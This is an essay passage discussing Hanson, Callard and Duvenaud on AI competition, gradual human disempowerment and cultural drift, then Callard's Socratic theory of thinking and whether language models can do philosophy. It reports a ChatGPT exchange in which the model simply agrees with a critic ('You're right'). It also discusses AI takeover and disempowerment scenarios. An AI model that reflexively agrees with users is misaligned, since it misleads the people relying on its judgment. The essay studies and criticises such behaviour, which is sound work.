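Callard then asked whether people might recognise the benefits only afterwards, making it pointless to argue for them in advance. Hanson thought that enough historical examples could persuade people that such benefits probably exist. Even so, the people harmed by a conflict are often not the people who gain from it. Past wars also left survivors who could learn from the result, but a war between nuclear powers might leave none, and then no selection would take place.

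### Who controls AI when many compete

In May 2023 Callard and Hanson released the episodes *Alignment and Competition* and *AI Risk*, the second with David Duvenaud as guest. No transcript of either was available, so this section relies on other interviews for Duvenaud's and Hanson's views.

Hanania writes in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* that Hanson puts the chance that a fast AI takeoff ends the world at less than 1%. In a fast takeoff, an AI improves too quickly for anyone to respond. Without a fast takeoff, many AIs would probably have to coexist.

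The difference greatly affects how people think about control. In *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, the AI researcher Millidge contrasts the two cases. If one system improves itself far beyond all the others, its values decide everything, so making sure they are good is almost the only thing that matters. If there are trillions of AIs in some economic or military balance, their makers' intentions may matter less than what the balance rewards. Millidge calls the second case "AI polytheism" and names *The Age of Em* among the few attempts to describe it.

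Duvenaud now argues that humans could lose control in such a world even if every AI faithfully did what its owner wanted, a process he calls gradual disempowerment. Wiblin, who interviewed him in August 2025, reports that Duvenaud puts the probability of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values, at 70–80%. Shapira's interview with him is titled *Top AI Professor Has 85% P(Doom)*. Duvenaud led an alignment evaluations team at the AI company Anthropic during a sabbatical in 2023–24. *David Duvenaud*, a profile by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, describes his main subject as how to keep states and institutions aligned with human interests.

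In the interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Duvenaud says that Western states have treated their citizens well for the last 200 or 300 years because they needed them, and because freedom and private property were the best way to achieve growth. Once machines do the work, he argues, a state will gain little by educating its citizens or sharing power with them. Citizens living on a basic income will have plenty of time, and their only way to get richer will be to campaign for larger payments to their own group. Duvenaud expects this to make politics so unstable that governments that still listen to their citizens will be at a disadvantage.

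Duvenaud's argument is a problem for Hanson, who relies on competition between countries to keep governments from decaying. If Duvenaud is right, that competition rewards whatever makes a country strong, and it has protected ordinary people only while they were useful. The pressure that stops a government from living off its citizens could also lead it to see them as parasites once they are no longer useful.

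Economists usually reply that people will always be able to find work at some wage, because even a much more productive partner gains from trading with them. Duvenaud accepts the principle but thinks employing people could be more trouble than their output is worth, just as firms don't want to hire 12-year-olds even at a dollar an hour. Hanson already assumes in his em scenario that humans will have to retire, and he expects them to live on their capital. The disagreement is therefore more about whether states that no longer need humans would keep protecting people's property.

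Duvenaud's biggest reason for hope is that people will have AI advisers that can warn them and help them act together. He doubts this will be enough. Many people could see the First World War coming, and their efforts to prevent it partly made things worse. A government may also refuse to let citizens use an AI that would help them organise against it. He does not claim to know whether better coordination or stronger competition will win.

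Much of this was more remote in May 2023, when the two episodes came out. Most people then knew AI as a chatbot that answered questions. By late 2026, AI agents were completing long, skilled tasks on their own.

### Hanson's worry about cultural drift

Duvenaud, citing Hanson, also thinks that culture may stop serving human interests. Groups whose culture was bad enough used to lose out to other groups or copy them. His extreme example is the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that he describes as rejecting both violence and sex. This pressure is weaker now, partly because we are richer and share one global culture. According to Duvenaud, Hanson fears that culture now drifts at random and will probably get worse.

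In September 2025 Hanson and Callard returned to culture in *The Clash of Culture* (listed in the podcast feed as *The Crisis of Culture*). No transcript of that episode was available either, but Hanson explained how the worry had changed him in *Can We Change Values?*, recorded that December. Studying cultural evolution had convinced him that many familiar packages of values may fade because they are not adaptive enough, meaning they do too little to help the people who hold them survive and spread. He came to care more about adaptiveness, then noticed that the adaptive cultures of the past had not been very libertarian, and became substantially less libertarian himself.

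Hanson can consistently welcome strange descendants and still worry that our own culture will leave none, although this worry seems at first to reverse his tolerance of value drift. The worry is not new, since he had already said in *Future Generations* that nothing now disciplines the world's norms. It also does not commit him to value lock-in. Info-Tech Research Group's *Robin Hanson*, the summary of an interview with him, reports that he thinks we should regard AI as our descendants and suggests that cultural evolution may be a bigger threat to humanity than technology.

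Hanson once told Grace, in the conversation that Lantz paraphrases, that his most confident prediction was that our descendants would be adaptive to their circumstances. That can still be true if today's dominant culture fades, because whoever replaces it will be adaptive, though they may inherit very little from us.

The new worry weakens one of Hanson's arguments for tolerance. He asks people to judge coming changes by how glad they are of past ones. But by his own account, competition between societies removed many bad norms in the past. If that has largely stopped, past changes are a poor guide to the next ones. They could still be a guide for machine descendants that competed in separate groups, but a single worldwide economy of AIs would have the same problem as a single worldwide culture.

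Hanson had explained that he used to take adaptiveness for granted because he assumed it was compatible with everything else he valued. Callard suggested that people who are repulsed by AI might think "those of us who aren't" are making the same mistake about humanity. On this view, everyone values humanity, but those who aren't repulsed have not noticed how fragile it is or what might conflict with it. Hanson saw the parallel and compared people repulsed by AI to conservatives who have spent a lifetime loving a certain America and find that the young, who grew up in a different one, don't care about it as much.

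Callard asked how people with such different attachments could talk to each other. If they can only check whether their values are consistent, she said, the conservative has no way to persuade the young, because there is nothing inconsistent about not caring. But if people can learn to care more about something they now value only a little, the conservative might be able to show them what they are missing. Someone might likewise be able to show Hanson what is worth keeping about human beings.

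## Thinking as conversation, and whether a language model can take part

Callard's hope that one person can show another what he is missing fits the theory of thinking in her book *Open Socrates*. In her view, thinking in the full sense is what two people do when they disagree about a question and try to settle it together. What someone does alone counts as thinking because it resembles that. Most of us assume instead that thinking happens in the head and that conversation reports it afterwards.

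### Two rules that one person cannot follow at once

The argument starts from *The Will to Believe*, an 1896 essay in which William James gives anyone who wants knowledge two commandments, to believe truths and to avoid errors. Callard explained to Kent Bye in Voices of VR's *The Socratic Immersive Experience with Agnes Callard* that these look like one commandment only in retrospect, when we already know that a belief was true and that whoever held it avoided an error. Someone who does not yet know whether a claim is true has to choose between them. If she mainly wants truths, she must risk believing something false. If she mainly wants to avoid error, as James's opponent W. K. Clifford urged, she should suspend judgment on almost everything, and she will end up with few truths.

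Knowledge requires both. A lucky guess is not knowledge, and someone who commits herself to nothing has nothing to test. A scientist has to propose a theory before anyone can examine it. Once she has proposed it, she wants it to be right, so she is worse at finding its faults than someone with no stake in it. Callard's solution, which she attributes to Socrates, is to divide the work between two people. One must always offer an answer, while the other asks questions and rejects any answer that still seems faulty.

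This matters most for what Callard calls untimely questions, which we are already acting on an answer to when we first ask them. In Nautilus' *Argue Your Way to a Fuller Life* (2025), she gives the example of Tolstoy, who in middle age could not stop asking whether it mattered if he raised his children well. Parents cannot suspend judgment about that while they raise their children, so they have to examine their answer while relying on it. Callard thinks other people can easily see mistakes in such answers that we can hardly see ourselves.

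She also separates questions from problems. A problem gets in the way of something you were already doing, and once you solve it you carry on. Someone who asks where her keys are wants to leave the house, so any answer that gets her out of the door will do. "When was Napoleon born?" is usually a problem too, because the person asking is happy to let an expert decide what counts as a correct answer. Someone who asks a real question, such as what justice is, wants the understanding itself. Alan Turing turned the question of whether machines can think into a problem when he proposed a test for them to pass. Callard notes that when machines passed it, people mostly asked for another test.

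Plato's *Laches* contains a short example of a refutation. Laches, a general, says that courage is endurance of the soul. Socrates gets him to agree that courage is always admirable and that foolish endurance is harmful and not admirable, so Laches narrows his answer to wise endurance. Socrates then describes two soldiers. One holds his position because he has worked out that help is coming and that he has the stronger ground. The other, in the opposing army, holds out with none of these advantages. Laches says the second man is braver, but has to agree that he is also more foolish. Foolish endurance now counts as courage, which contradicts what Laches accepted earlier. He says he still thinks he knows what courage is but cannot put it into words. Socrates has refuted him using only what Laches granted, without offering a theory of his own.

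### The Bayesian objection

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in his *Book Review* of *Open Socrates*, thinks there was never a difficulty to solve. In his view beliefs come in degrees, and a person revises them by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in. When she has to act, she weighs one kind of mistake against the other. Suppose that believing a truth is worth *T*, believing a falsehood costs *F*, and suspending judgment is worth nothing. She should then treat a claim as true when its probability *p* is high enough that

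*pT* > (1 − *p*)*F*, or equivalently *p* > *F*/(*T* + *F*)

If a false belief is three times as bad as a true one is good, the threshold for believing a claim is 75% confidence. Mowshowitz says that James and Clifford are arguing about "price". Clifford considers error worse than James does, and one person can weigh error against truth alone.

Mowshowitz is just as impatient with Meno's paradox, which asks how anyone can search for something without knowing what it is. He says checking an answer is different from producing one, so people can recognise answers they could not have produced. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the review adds that a searcher can start with a rough idea and refine it. Mowshowitz also doubts that questions can be clearly distinguished from problems. Archimedes supposedly shouted "Eureka" on solving the problem of how to measure the purity of a king's gold crown.

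Callard could accept the arithmetic and still say that it doesn't address her point. The formula takes *p* as given, but someone with a stake in a claim is likely to get *p* wrong. She told Nautilus that before every talk she tries to think of the audience's objections, and every time somebody asks something that surprises her. An ideal Bayesian also sees everything that her beliefs imply, which no real person does. Laches already held the beliefs that contradicted his answer, but he needed someone to put them side by side. He received no new evidence. Callard described a related puzzle to the Center for Ethics and Education: whatever we learn from other people either follows from what we already believed or does not. Laches learned something of the first kind, which an ideal Bayesian would already have known.

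Mowshowitz replies that people do this for themselves all the time. According to Dawn's review of *Open Socrates*, a person thinking alone first discards falsehoods and then affirms what is true. Mowshowitz says he can switch between the two jobs without pausing, and that he asks other people to look for problems once he can no longer find any. He therefore considers other people useful but not necessary.

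Mowshowitz supports this with estimates about a puzzle in Plato's *Meno*, where Socrates asks an enslaved boy to double the area of a square whose sides are 2 feet long. The boy tries sides of 4 feet, which give an area of 16, and then 3 feet, which give 9. Socrates then draws the diagonal, and the square built on it has an area of 8. Mowshowitz thinks this nearly gives the boy the answer. He cites an estimate by Claude, an AI model, that about 65% of his readers could solve the puzzle alone within ten minutes. Claude also estimated that if two people who would have failed alone worked together, only about 15% of pairs would succeed. These are a model's guesses, and geometry is a favorable case for his argument because nobody's way of life depends on the answer. Callard counts the boy's work as thinking only because it resembles real thinking.

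Mowshowitz is right that Callard has not shown self-examination to be impossible. She argues more convincingly for the weaker claim that we examine ourselves badly where we have the most to lose. That is reason enough to value a good partner in thinking, which might be a machine.

### What Callard has said about chatbots

*Open Socrates* says that to count as thinking, a computer would have to play the part of either James or Clifford well enough to help us inquire into an untimely question.

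In the Voices of VR interview, which Bye recorded on 18 January 2025, Callard said that the partner in an inquiry could in principle "absolutely" be something other than a human being, because a thinker does not have to consist of cells. She had tried doing philosophy with ChatGPT, mostly earlier versions, and she agreed with the philosopher Rebecca Lowe that the newer one could make insightful points. But she missed a certain tension and excitement, and she thought this was because ChatGPT "does not want anything", including to know anything. She finds people who are only trying to be helpful dull in the same way. A human partner has a conception of what is good and her own reasons for being in the conversation. Callard concluded that AIs would need desires before we could trust them to be "the other half of our mind", and she expected philosophy to remain a human activity for quite some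 time.

These were brief remarks about the ChatGPT of early 2025, in an interview mostly about other things. The book's test concerns only how well the machine plays its part, while in the interview Callard also wants it to care how the conversation turns out.

### Whether it is enough to refute well

Callard's theory can support either standard, though the arguments that follow are inferences from it and not her own.

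The case for the book's standard is that the asker only has to find faults. Socrates refuted Laches without a theory of courage. A person struggles to refute herself because she wants to be right, but a chatbot that wants nothing does not have this weakness. Aneesh Sathe, in *Chatbots, Bats & Broken Oracles*, reaches a similar conclusion from the book. He expects language models to play Socrates because their training on human writing gives them enough in common with us, and they have infinite patience and "no internal urge to be right". Callard's teaching offers some support for this. She told Bye that she presents her students with Descartes' argument for the existence of God and tells them they must accept it unless they can show which premise is false, an exercise that works whether or not she believes the argument.

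But an asker must also be able to recognise when an answer is good enough. Socrates had reason to care what courage is, since he too had to act bravely and would have had to live by any answer he accepted. A machine that can object to every answer does little to help the other person tell which objections matter.

A machine that gives in too easily is also a poor partner for inquiry. In *Mini-Heap* (2026), Justin Weinberg, who runs the philosophy news site Daily Nous, links to an exchange in which a critic tells ChatGPT that it is a bad Bayesian because it tends simply to agree with counterarguments instead of asking whether they are better or worse than expected. ChatGPT replied, "You're right". One exchange is thin evidence about how models behave, but agreement from a partner that agrees with everything is worthless. Socratic inquiry depends on resisting the rush to agree that Callard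 finds in small talk.

The answerer's role is harder for a machine to fill. Callard told Nautilus that Socratic inquiry exposes the core ideas that make us who we are, and that those ideas could be shattered. If a chatbot has no such ideas, it loses nothing when refuted, and only the human can be changed by the conversation.

A machine without desires could therefore still be a useful asker, because the person who lives by the answer can judge for herself whether an objection is good. It is much harder to see how such a machine could be a full partner in Callard's sense. But desire may not be what it lacks. A system that held its position until it met a good counterargument, and then conceded, would supply much of the tension Callard found lacking, whether or not it wanted anything.

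Hanson would reply that little human conversation meets this standard. In *Better Babblers*, a 2017 post on Overcoming Bias, he argues that much of what people say relies on simple correlations about which words and ideas go together, with little grasp of any deeper structure. He finds this in student essays, polite conversation and inspirational TED talks, and he thinks machines can learn to produce the same kind of talk. Callard has a similar complaint about small talk. She told Bye that on a short trip to London, people asked her some 50 times when she had arrived and when she was leaving, until she felt "like a robot".

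Hanson notices the difference when he sets an exam question whose right answer is not the one the usual associations suggest, because most students get it wrong. Socrates' two soldiers are a test of the same kind, so a machine that could only babble would do poorly in Socrates' role. The best systems have moved well beyond babble, at least in mathematics, where they have disproved a long-standing conjecture in discrete geometry.

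### How well AI systems do philosophy

David Strohmaier (2026), in *AI for Philosophy*, cites that result but says there is no well-documented case yet of an AI system solving a philosophical problem. Strohmaier, a philosopher and computer scientist at Cambridge, finds that the models struggle to produce truly new insights and tend to dwell on minor technical points. He is more hopeful about their ability to test theories. AI agents can formalize large numbers of published theories and then use software tools to construct counterexamples. He expects this to work best in areas such as decision theory and formal epistemology, where the results can be checked. Testing theories is the asker's job, but a definition of courage is much harder to formalize than an axiom of decision theory.

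Weinberg (2026), in *A Failure of Expectation Calibration*, reports on a study published in 2026 in which Yibo Meng and three colleagues followed 16 philosophy scholars for three years to see how they judged AI. The scholars assessed anonymised philosophical responses, rated their own familiarity with generative AI and its philosophical abilities, and gave interviews about how their attitudes were changing. As they became more familiar with AI, they increasingly recognised its formal competence, but they also drew sharper boundaries around what they regarded as genuinely philosophical thinking. They may have raised their standards once AI met them, as people did with Turing's test, or experience may have taught them what was missing. Either way, the study is better evidence about these philosophers' standards than about whether an AI can take part in an inquiry.

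Finished texts are weak evidence on that point too. Peer-reviewed journals have published AI-written articles, as Weinberg (2026) notes in *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research*, but an article does not show how its author would respond to an unforeseen objection.

Graham Clay's *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (2026) describes Pensatura, a working prototype that he is developing with Caleb Ontiveros. It coordinates AI tasks that investigate sources, develop arguments and examine objections. Each argument includes its premises and an explicit claim about how they support the conclusion, so that a later objection can target that claim. The system checks formalised arguments with Lean, a program for verifying proofs, and for now it covers only philosophical questions about AI research. Pensatura has one system do both of Callard's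 jobs, much as Mowshowitz has one mind do both.

Clay's aim is "philosophy on demand", delivered quickly enough to inform important decisions. By Callard's distinction, an official who needs a judgment in time for a decision has a problem to solve and is not asking a question. The judgment may be excellent, but if she takes it on trust, she will do no better than Laches when someone asks her to defend it.
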